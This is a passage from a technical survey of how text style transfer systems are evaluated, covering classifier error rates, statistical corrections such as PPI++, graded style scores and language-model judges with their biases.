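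A classifier that relies on typical words will accept nearly all the good swaps, because each contains such a word, and many of the bad ones for the same reason. Its sensitivity is therefore high and its specificity low, as for system A.

A system that paraphrases freely might turn "The soup was delicious" into "I left most of the soup". The new sentence is negative but contains no typical negative word, so the classifier may reject it. If the system's failures mostly keep the old sentiment in plain words, the classifier will reject those too. The classifier then has lower sensitivity and higher specificity on this system's outputs, as for system B.

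The pattern depends on the task. In the Russian detoxification competition, the classifier's scores matched human judgments most closely for the two systems that delete or replace toxic words, perhaps because any insult they leave behind is explicit.

A classifier's error rates can also differ greatly between two systems built on the same family of model. In Logacheva and colleagues' results, the classifier scored the large ruT5 model well above the basic one, but people ranked the basic one higher. The classifier rejected only 5% of the large model's outputs, although 27% were toxic. Even if every rejection was correct, its specificity on that model was only about 19%. The team behind the large model had used automatic scores to choose among 20 candidates for each sentence, which probably lowered the specificity.

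Metrics that give graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels can have the same problem. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) argue that "a measuring stick should not change length depending on the measured object". They studied XCOMET, the translation metric that agreed best with people in a 2023 competition, on 15 Chinese-to-English systems. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where a perfect translation gets 0 and errors subtract points.

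They then fitted one curve to all the systems to convert XCOMET scores into human scores. Depending on the system, the converted average was between 0.8 points too low and 2.0 points too high, a spread of 2.8 points. The human scores of the top eleven systems spanned only 2.5 points. XCOMET's ranking reversed the top two systems and placed the worst 12th instead of 15th. *Favi-Score* (2024), which measures how far automatic preference ratings favour one system over another, found some favouritism in every metric it tested.

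Shared mistakes are another cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for each model. A style classifier trained on the same corpus as one of the systems could favour that system in the same way.

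### A correction that picked the wrong winner

Labelling outputs from every system is expensive, so evaluators may measure the classifier's error rates on one system and reuse them for the next. Fiedler studied when this is safe. It is safe with the Rogan-Gladen formula if the error rates are the same for both systems. If they differ, the correction also divides the mismatch by J, so the bias is largest when the classifier is poor. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid this, because Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator when it is adjusted to use another system's labels.

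Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, each with a confidence interval. The first is J for each system; a low J makes corrected estimates unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the two systems' values of J. If its interval excludes zero, the systems should not share error rates. An interval that includes zero is necessary for sharing them but not sufficient.

In Fiedler's simulations, one system was truly five points better than the other. When ΔJ was fixed at 0.05, intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.30 for one system and ΔJ increased from zero. By the time ΔJ reached 0.30, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels from each system performed much better in both sets.

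Fiedler's real data concern answers to exam questions, not style transfer. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two larger models read the reasoning, without the final answer letter, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key gave the true labels. In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points. The table shows each method's estimate of the lead, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

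| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction, which used error rates measured on Qwen 2.5, made the error two to three times as large. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half from each model, and correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it overstated the lead about threefold. With such poor judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, and it overshot by similar amounts with both judges, so Gemma 3 probably happened to do unusually well on the labelled questions.

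The diagnostics clearly showed that the judges were worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for Gemma 3. J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3 but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5, and both intervals for ΔJ were well below zero. Most of the gap in J came from sensitivity, although Fiedler emphasizes the judges' low specificity on Gemma 3. Both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct solutions and 98% or 99% of Qwen 2.5's. With Mistral Large as judge, the difference in sensitivity alone would lower Gemma 3's score relative to Qwen 2.5's by about 19 points, while Gemma 3's true lead would raise it by only 2.

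In mathematics, Gemma 3's true lead was only 0.3 points, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The raw scores still put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, and the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 and 5.7. All four of these intervals excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the true difference.

ΔJ can miss a mismatch because it adds sensitivity and specificity. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 89% for Gemma 3 and 95% for Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In engineering, the same judge's specificity was 64% for Gemma 3 and 80% for Qwen 2.5, also a clear difference, but the interval for ΔJ included zero. The raw scores in engineering showed a lead of 9.3 points, when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as ΔJ.

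These judges were worse than a decent style classifier should be, so errors as large as those in biology are less likely in style transfer. But sensitivity gaps that large are possible, as the low scores of human rewrites on Yelp suggest.

### Retraining the same system

Even with a perfect classifier, a comparison can depend on chance in training. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so training the same design twice gives two systems with different scores.

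In 2019, Tikhonov and colleagues measured how much scores on Yelp vary when the same system is retrained. They took the 2017 model of Hu, Yang and colleagues, three variants of it, and a more recent system with public code, and trained each from scratch five times. Between runs of the same system, style accuracy differed by up to 5 points, and BLEU between input and output, their measure of content preservation, differed by up to 8. The error margins of different systems overlapped considerably, and some published results fell within one another's margins.

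If five runs span 5 points, their standard deviation is about 2 points. The difference between single runs of two such systems would then vary by about ±6 points from retraining alone. The five highest scores in Pang's Yelp comparison are within 5.5 points of one another. Tikhonov and colleagues partly blame the variation on training components in which two networks compete. Many systems of the time used such components, so the variation may be smaller for other designs. A test interval based on one trained copy doesn't measure variation from retraining.

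Higher accuracy also came with lower BLEU, both across designs and across runs of the same design. A developer who picks the run with the highest accuracy could therefore lose content without noticing. Tikhonov and colleagues recommend reporting error margins for both measures and claiming progress only when both improve.

They also argued that once systems score well on both measures, higher scores no longer indicate better style transfer, and that some systems had reached that point by 2019. To show this, they replaced each output that a style classifier had rejected with an accepted output for a different input, choosing the one that overlapped most with the original input. This raised style accuracy to 100%, while BLEU with the input changed no more than it does when a system is retrained. The altered set was plainly worse, because many inputs were now paired with a rewrite of a different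 sentence.

As a remedy, they proposed adding BLEU between the output and a human rewrite. But they acknowledge that the same trick raised that score too. Copying the input also raises it.

### How to compare two systems

Without human labels, researchers sometimes repeat a comparison with a second judge. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 clear comparisons. Their worst judge gave a significant conclusion in 14 of them, and 7 of those conclusions were right. Requiring a better judge to agree raised the share of right conclusions to 7 out of 8, but left 15 comparisons without a conclusion. Combining the two best judges didn't help, because both made the same single mistake. Without labels, an evaluator cannot tell a good pair of judges from a bad one.

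A sound comparison therefore needs some labels from both systems:

1. **Use the same inputs.** Run both systems on the same test sentences and score them with the same frozen classifier and threshold.
2. **Resample in pairs.** Draw test inputs at random with replacement, keep both systems' verdicts for each one, and recalculate the difference. The middle 95% of several thousand repetitions is the interval. Pairing helps because some inputs are hard for both systems. If the classifier accepted both outputs for 720 of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier example, the interval would narrow from ±3.4 points to ±2.6.
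3. **Train each system several times.** Five runs are a reasonable start. Report the spread, and resample the runs as well as the inputs. If only one set of a rival's outputs is available, the conclusion applies to those outputs and not to the method.
4. **Label a random sample from each system.** Von Däniken and colleagues already advised in 2022 that error rates need separate estimates for each system. Use the same inputs for both samples, and keep the raters blind.
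5. **Compare the error rates, then correct each score separately.** Report sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, and the differences between them, with intervals. Use PPI++ with each system's own labels.
6. **Weaken the claim if the diagnostics are bad.** Fiedler warns against responding by choosing whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.

In the earlier example, 200 labels per system would show a clear difference in specificity of 30 points, give or take 19. PPI++ would then put B ahead by about 5 points, give or take 6, which is enough to withdraw the claim that A is better but not to establish that B is. The evaluator would need roughly 700 labels per system for an 80% chance of showing that B is better. Smaller differences require far more labels. Von Däniken and colleagues calculate that separating two systems 2 points apart takes about 5,000 human ratings, or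 2,500 combined with 10,000 verdicts from a judge that is 70% accurate.

Few style transfer projects can collect that many labels. A paper with 200 labels per system could still report that the classifier accepts more of A's outputs and also far more of A's failures, but that there are too few labels to tell which system changes the style more often.

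## Replacing the yes-or-no label with a graded score

Turning a classifier's score into a yes-or-no label at a threshold of 0.5 discards information. An output that scores 0.55 for formality counts the same as one that scores 0.98, although readers might call the first "somewhat formal" and the second "very formal". The threshold can also turn a small scoring error into a wrong label. If the classifier's scores are 0.04 too low, an output that should have scored 0.52 fails, while one that should have scored 0.90 still passes. Formality transfer systems produce many nearly neutral sentences, so these wrong labels are common.

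### Regression on human ratings

A regression model predicts a number instead of a category. Briakou and colleagues recommend using one to score formality. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on about 5,000 English sentences that people had rated from −3 to +3, then applied the models to system outputs in four languages. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the predictions and human ratings of the same outputs.

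| Model | English | Brazilian Portuguese | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| mBERT | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The two models had almost the same F1 scores when used as yes-or-no classifiers of human-written text, but XLM-R was clearly better outside English in the graded test on system outputs.

It is less clear how much regression improves on classification. The case against the classifiers is that they make errors near neutral, not that they correlate less well with the same ratings. The regression model also ordered only 25 of 40 pairs of systems as people did, when guessing would get 20. This was a hard test, because people ranked the systems on meaning and fluency as well as formality. But among the earlier papers that Briakou and colleagues reviewed, two evaluations used a graded model and had human ratings of style, and in both, the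 system the model scored highest was not the one the raters scored highest.

The main drawback of a regression model is that people must rate thousands of sentences to train it, whereas a classifier can learn from existing labels, such as the website a text came from. For formality, Briakou and colleagues found such ratings only in English.

### Averaging the classifier's confidence

Without human ratings, researchers can average the probabilities that an ordinary classifier already computes:

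mean confidence = (1/n) · Σ P(target style | output i)

The 2024 TextDetox competition measured style this way. Protasov and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the classifier's calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are in the target style. If the classifier were calibrated on a system's outputs, its mean confidence would equal the true transfer rate, apart from chance variation.

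A classifier that is calibrated on the training corpus may not be calibrated on the outputs. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is calibrated when two classes are equally common but not when 80% of cases belong to one of them.

Suppose a classifier gives every text a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of being in the target style, and is calibrated on a balanced corpus. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0.90. If a system has a true transfer rate of 80%, the classifier gives 0.9 to 74% of its outputs and 0.1 to the rest. Style accuracy is then 74%, while mean confidence is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 69%, so averaging the probabilities gives a worse estimate of the true rate than counting labels.

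Bayes' rule gives the correction. When the share of target-style texts changes from 50% to 80%, a probability P becomes

P′ = 0.8P / (0.8P + 0.2(1 − P))

This changes 0.9 to 0.973 and 0.1 to 0.308, which makes the average exactly 80%. But the formula requires the true transfer rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves a general version of this. When the new data differ from the training data, calibrating a classifier, estimating the share of positives and predicting the classifier's accuracy are equivalent problems, so solving one solves the other two. Calibrating a judge for a system's outputs is therefore no easier than estimating the true transfer rate.

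The classifier's confidence also doesn't track human judgement much better than its label does. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human judgement on English outputs. For sentiment, both had a correlation of 0.51. For detoxification, the correlation was 0.39 for confidence and 0.36 for the label.

The revised detoxification score of Protasov and colleagues depends less on calibration because it compares the output with the input and a human rewrite. If the classifier is overconfident but still ranks the three texts correctly, the comparisons don't change. A system also gains nothing by going further than the human rewrite, which is a sensible limit for other styles too, since an email can be too formal. However, the score requires a human rewrite of every input.

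### Measuring the change from the input

*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) measures how far the style has moved. A classifier gives a probability for each style, for both the input and the output. The earth mover's distance between these two distributions is the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Mir and colleagues make the distance negative if the output has moved away from the target style, and call the result direction-corrected.

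With two styles that are one unit apart, the measure is simply the output's probability of the target style minus the input's. Suppose that the task is to make a review positive and that the classifier gives the input a probability of 0.10:

| Output's probability of being positive | Yes-or-no label | Direction-corrected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Failure | −0.05 |
| 0.10 (a copy) | Failure | 0 |
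| 0.45 | Failure | +0.35 |
| 0.55 | Success | +0.45 |
| 0.95 | Success | +0.85 |

The outputs at 0.45 and 0.55 now get similar scores, and the one at 0.95 scores much higher. Relative accuracy would keep only the sign of the last column. A disadvantage is that the highest possible score depends on the input. Rewriting a mild complaint that starts at 0.40 can gain at most 0.60, while rewriting a furious one can gain almost 1.

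Mir and colleagues tested the measure on Yelp outputs from three systems. Three crowd workers rated how much each output's style differed from its input's, on a scale of 1 to 5. With a fastText classifier, the measure's average Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.543, compared with 0.516 for the usual target-style score. With TextCNN, the correlations were 0.558 and 0.537.

These gains are small and come almost entirely from one system, Delete/Retrieve. For the other two systems, the correlation rose by less than 0.01 with either classifier. One likely reason is that sentiment classifiers give most sentences probabilities close to 0 or 1. If nearly every input starts near 0, subtracting its probability barely changes the score. In the newer English outputs that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, an earth mover's distance agreed with human judgments less well than the yes-or-no label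 did. The measure may be more useful for styles with several levels, such as one to five stars, but Mir and colleagues tested only styles with two levels.

### Comparing instructions to a language model

All the measures so far need a model trained on the style in question. Pauli and colleagues avoid this by using a general language model, which can calculate how probable any text is as a response to an instruction. They give the model the input sentence with one of three instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each instruction, they record the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the output, given the tokens before it. The style score is

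S = (1/n) · Σ [P_style − max(P_paraphrase, P_repeat)]

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A token raises the score if it is more probable as part of a restyled sentence than as part of a paraphrase or copy.

Suppose a system changes "the food was bad" to "the food was great", and "great" has a probability of 0.50 under the style instruction and 0.02 under the better of the other two, which adds 0.48. Suppose each of the three copied words has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.98, which subtracts 0.08 per word. The score is (0.48 − 3 × 0.08)/4 = 0.06. If the same change occurred in a sentence with eight copied words, the score would be about −0.02. With these invented numbers, a successful rewrite gets a negative score just because the sentence is longer, so zero isn't a natural boundary between success and failure.

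Pauli and colleagues tested the score with two small Llama 3 models (3 billion and 8 billion parameters). The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of style strength.

| Rated texts | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp sentiment, from Mir and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pauli and colleagues' own test set | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Simplifications written by people | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Inappropriate arguments made appropriate | 0.27 | 0.32 |
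| Formality | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Simplifications written by systems | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On Yelp, the score does about as well as the trained classifiers that Mir and colleagues used, and it needs no labelled reviews. On formality, it does badly compared with the BERT classifier that Lai and colleagues tested on the same ratings. This may be because language models tend to paraphrase informal sentences into fairly formal ones, so subtracting the paraphrase probability removes much of the change that the score should detect. Asking a much larger Llama model for a rating worked better on four of the six sets.

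### Content scores that allow for the style change

A graded style score is higher for stronger style changes, which usually alter more words. Common content measures compare the output with the input, so the same changes may lower the content score.

Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites to separate style changes from content errors. Each source sentence has one rewrite that changes the style strongly but keeps the content, and another that stays closer to the original wording but contains an error. One task was to write a more positive version of a headline about a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil. The faulty rewrite keeps most of the words but has China's president lunching with "the Brazilian first lady".

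On outputs from existing systems, BLEU between input and output correlated with human ratings of content at 0.57 on average, and BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, at 0.69. On the new test set, these correlations fell to −0.17 and 0.11. Pauli and colleagues suggest that good rewrites in the older data happened to resemble their inputs. They designed the new set to make similarity misleading, so it exaggerates how often the problem would arise in practice, but it does show that these measures cannot be used to distinguish a style change from an error.

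Their own content score uses the same three instructions:

C = (1/n) · Σ log max(P_style, P_paraphrase, P_repeat)

A token lowers the score only if it is improbable in a rewrite, in a paraphrase and in a copy. "Great" is probable in a positive rewrite, but "first lady" is improbable in all three. With the 8B model, the correlation was 0.59 on the older outputs and 0.57 on the new set, although it was close to zero on the new set's sentiment examples.

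Mir and colleagues had already proposed the simpler remedy of hiding words that strongly predict either style before comparing the content. This also increased human raters' agreement on content, raising Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) from 0.17 to 0.30.

### Distances between authors' styles

For authors who are not in any classifier's training data, researchers often use style embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Training typically moves the vectors of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart. The cosine similarity of two vectors ranges from −1, when they point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

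Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, calculate two scores from it:

towards = (1 + cos(output, target author's sample)) / 2

away = (1 − cos(output, input)) / 2

A system can get a perfect "towards" score by copying the sample of the target author's writing. Tran and colleagues saw something close to this when they simply asked a Llama model to imitate Reddit users. Measured with an embedding called LUAR, the outputs' similarity to the target author was 0.849, compared with 0.656 for their own method, A3S, on the same model. But the outputs overlapped heavily with the author's sample (0.591, against 0.039 for A3S) and kept little of the input's meaning. They excluded these results from the comparison as copying.

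The ranking can also depend on which embedding is used. On Reddit, a rival system, TinyStyler, scored higher than the version of A3S built on the Qwen model with two of three embeddings. TinyStyler uses one of those two embeddings to generate its text, and its outputs were 4.4 times as long as the inputs. Longer text gives an embedding more evidence of style to match. People preferred A3S in 114 of the 185 comparisons that were not ties.

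In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings can pick which of two texts is closer in style to a reference text. Guessing would score 50%. In the easiest test, the wrong text came from another author and another domain, such as news instead of email. In the next, both texts came from the same domain. In the last, a language model wrote both texts but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

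| Measure | Different domains | Authors in one domain | Model-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance embedding | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Wegmann embedding | 91.0% | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |

The embeddings did worst on the texts most like a style transfer system's outputs, and simple word overlap did better on them. Some of the embeddings' apparent errors may be correct judgments, because the test assumes that the sample always brought the model's text closer to the author's style. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first column would trust the embeddings far too much.

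Style transfer keeps the input's topic, so an embedding that recognises authors by their topics will tend to underrate good imitations. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found no embedding that was best at everything. A version of LUAR was the best at finding other texts by the same author, but its accuracy was only 10.6% when the task included a distractor text with the same topic and a different style. StyleDistance, which was trained to ignore content, scored 44.2% on that task. This is still low, and StyleDistance's lead is partly due to its having been trained on some of the test datasets.

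Evaluators should at least check that an embedding separates the authors they are studying. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared every pair among 319 posts by 30 students, using StyleDistance embeddings reduced to 128 numbers per text. Pairs by the same student were more similar on average, with a t-statistic of 34.7, but with more than 50,000 pairs even a modest difference gives a large t-statistic. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a pair by the same student would be more similar than a pair by two students only about 74% of the time.

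### What an average score means

Replacing a classifier's label with a graded score doesn't change what the classifier has learned. On the Amazon dataset, inserting the word "game" would raise mean confidence just as it raised style accuracy. Regression and embedding models can learn similar shortcuts from their training data.

Graded scores may also not be comparable between styles. *StyleJudge* (2026) tests a model that grades images repainted in various artistic styles. Its average score ranged from 2.7 for pop art to 7.8 for watercolour, while the average human rating stayed between 4.8 and 6.4. People saw a much smaller difference between the styles, so the model's low score for pop art is not good evidence that pop art is far harder to imitate.

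The average of a graded score does not measure how often a system succeeds, even if the score is perfectly accurate. Suppose every output of one system has a formality of 0.6, while 60% of another system's outputs have a formality of 1 and the rest 0. Both systems average 0.6, but if success means scoring above 0.5, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds 60% of the time. A paper that reports a graded average should therefore also report the distribution of scores, or the share above a cut-off fixed in advance.

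Evaluators can also use a graded judge to estimate the true transfer rate. In prediction-powered inference, people still label a random sample of outputs yes or no, but p and p_L become the judge's average scores on the unlabelled and labelled outputs, and evaluators recalculate λ for the graded scores. The result still estimates the share of outputs that succeed. This estimate is more precise than one from yes-or-no verdicts only if the graded scores correlate better with the human labels, which evaluators can check on the labelled sample.

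## Using a large language model as the style judge

A large language model can judge style without any training on labelled examples of it. The evaluator writes a prompt that names the target style, shows the model the input and the output, and asks for a yes-or-no verdict or a rating. A program then extracts the answer from the model's reply. For formality, the prompt could be:

> Text A is informal. Text B is an attempt to rewrite it in a formal style. Is text B formal? Ignore any change in meaning. Count neutral or nonsensical text as not formal. Reply with 1 for yes or 0 for no.
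>
> A: cant make it 2nite sorry
>
> B: I regret that I cannot attend this evening.

Style accuracy is the share of outputs that get a 1. Unlike the likelihood-based score, this method needs only the model's reply, so it also works with hosted models that do not provide token probabilities.

The main advantage of a large language model judge is that a new style needs a new description instead of thousands of labelled sentences. The prompt can include the rules that human raters follow for neutral text, nonsense and topic, whereas a classifier learns whatever its labels reflect. The judge also sees the input, so the prompt must specify whether to judge the output on its own ("Is text B formal?") or its improvement over the input ("Is text B more formal than text A?").

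### An early test on Yelp

Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested large language models as style judges on Yelp outputs for which Mir and colleagues had collected human ratings. The 732 outputs came from three systems, 244 from each. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues wrote eleven prompts for style and averaged each model's answers across them. The scores from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a Spearman correlation of 0.574 with the human ratings, compared with 0.497 for the best of the trained classifiers, a BERT model.

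InstructGPT's advantage was not consistent. It was well ahead on outputs from Delete/Retrieve (0.584 against 0.408) but slightly behind on those from the cross-aligned autoencoder (0.543 against 0.559). Other language models did much worse than the classifiers. The largest versions of Falcon and Llama 2 reached 0.307 and 0.178, and the smaller ones were close to zero or negative. Yet the largest Llama 2 model had the highest correlation for fluency, so a model that judges one criterion well may judge another badly.

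The most successful prompt had the model rate how different the two sentences' styles were, without naming a target style. This matches what Mir and colleagues had asked their raters to do. But because no target is named, a system that made a negative review even more negative could get a high rating.

### Sentiment and detoxification in three languages

Mukherjee and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025. They used existing human ratings of outputs from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several fine-tuned BART models. The tasks were sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and detoxification in English and Hindi. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 8B judged each output twice, once on a scale of 1 to 5 and once with a yes or no. The classifier was a fine-tuned XLM-R. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings of single outputs.

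| Judge | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rating | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Trained classifier | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, rating | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

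GPT-4 beat the classifier on every task, even when limited to yes-or-no answers, so its lead does not depend on having a finer scale. Part of the lead may come from being given the input. On English sentiment, a measure of how far the output's style had shifted from the input's reached 0.67, better than the classifier's label but well below GPT-4.

Llama's ratings were almost useless, but its yes-or-no answers on English sentiment were nearly as good as the classifier's. An evaluator who tried only the rating prompt would have underestimated the model.

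GPT-4's advantage was largest for style. On English sentiment, its ratings of content preservation correlated with human ratings at 0.42, below the 0.54 for a simple embedding similarity. Its single rating of overall quality correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.32 for a combination of the usual automatic measures.

GPT-4 was judging outputs from GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, and the published correlations are not broken down by system, so they would not reveal any favouritism toward it. The sample yes-or-no prompt also gets the direction of transfer wrong, describing a softened complaint about prices as a change from positive to negative. If the experiments used the same wording, GPT-4's yes-or-no results may be too low.

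### Results with newer models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models newer than GPT-4 and Llama-3.1, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. Ten to fifteen people had rated each sentence on a scale of 1 to 7.

The models' sentiment ratings differed from the human average by 0.37 points per sentence. Toxicity was harder to rate, but the models' average ratings were off by 0.16 points, while two widely used classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, rated the sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points too low. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because it treats the probability that a text is toxic as a measure of how toxic it is. The sentences were also probably easier to judge than half-changed rewrites, because they were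 complete texts written by another language model.

The best evidence on actual detoxification outputs comes from Protasov and colleagues, who tested six prompted models in nine languages. Their revised classifier score, which uses the input and a human rewrite, beat all six only in Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini did well in every language.

Model judges can also come close to human agreement on less clear-cut styles. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a language model labelled stories for genre, style, tone and several aspects of quality. The model agreed with people 89.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% agreement between people. This comparison slightly favours the model because its labels were checked against the raters' combined judgment, which is less noisy than one person's.

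*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.858 between human and model style scores, after averaging the scores for each combination of five systems and four styles. Some of that agreement may only reflect that certain styles are harder to produce. Both people and the judge found that systems did well at being concise and struggled to be critical. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well the judge would rank the systems within one style.

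### Wording, scales and examples

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a weak model's output. When Ostheimer and colleagues called the sentences "A" and "B" instead of "S1" and "S2", most of Falcon's replies no longer contained a usable score. Averaging over all eleven prompts is an easy way to depend less on one wording, and it gave InstructGPT and Falcon a higher correlation than any single prompt did.

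Stronger models are less fragile, but the rating scale still affects them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points out of 7. The scale from −3 to 3 did worst, probably because the models took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". That scale suits formality better, since a text can be informal, neutral or formal.

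When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the prompt can change which kind of error it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Accuracy was about 96.5% on average and hardly depended on the prompt. But wrong acceptances made up 81% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. A more detailed prompt therefore acted somewhat like a higher threshold on a classifier. The measured accuracy is probably a little too high, because most of the "true" labels came from the judges' own majority vote.

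Example texts in the prompt can have an even larger effect. *SeenRef* (2026) studies language models each fine-tuned on one person's online comments. Judges saw three comments by an author and chose between an output from that author's model and one from another author's. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the right author's model 85.9% of the time when the three comments came from that model's training data, but 70.7% when they did not. The Claude judges' rate fell from 75.4% to 63.4%. Gemini 4 Argon's fell by only 3 points, which could be chance. The fine-tuned models had probably repeated details from their training comments, and the judges recognised them. No people rated these outputs, so the percentages don't measure the judges' accuracy.

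### Similar models and polished text

A judge may favour text from its own model or a related one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from the same model family by about as much. Hiding the models' names is not enough to prevent this, since it removed only about 8% of the bias.

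Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate this bias from real differences in quality. They gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in quality, and measured how much more often each model chose its own answer than a baseline would predict. More capable models were often no less biased, and several that were good at telling better answers from worse still clearly favoured their own. Having the judge compare answers on one aspect of quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. An evaluator should still avoid a judge from the same family as one of the systems.

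Judges may also prefer polished prose even when they are unrelated to the system being judged. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 short stories written by people and 100 written by language models. Human readers gave the two groups similar scores for fluency, 3.44 and 3.63 out of 5. The language model judge gave the human stories 4.43 and every machine-written story a 5. In style transfer, a judge like this could underrate human rewrites, and their scores would then be a misleading upper limit.

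Length is a related problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added meaningless padding to answers to see whether judges would prefer them. Their measure of this bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Reversing the order of the answers also changed 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges. Evaluators who ask for comparisons should therefore run both orders. Asking for a verdict on one output at a time avoids the order problem.

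### Weaker results in some languages

GPT-4's correlations for sentiment fell from 0.92 in English to 0.82 in Bengali. Differences between languages can be much larger for formality. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found correlations with human ratings of 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With only 30 texts per language, the true Russian correlation could plausibly be between 0 and 0.64, but the gap between German and Russian is probably real. Raters also agreed less with one another in Hebrew (0.62) than in English (0.81), which explains part of the gap between those two languages.

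A newer model, Gemini-3-Flash, had a narrower range of correlations with human judgments in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), which studies translations adapted to a particular audience. The correlations were above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. These figures are for overall translation quality, so they are only indirect evidence about style. A judge that works in English still needs to be tested separately in every other language.

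### When the model changes

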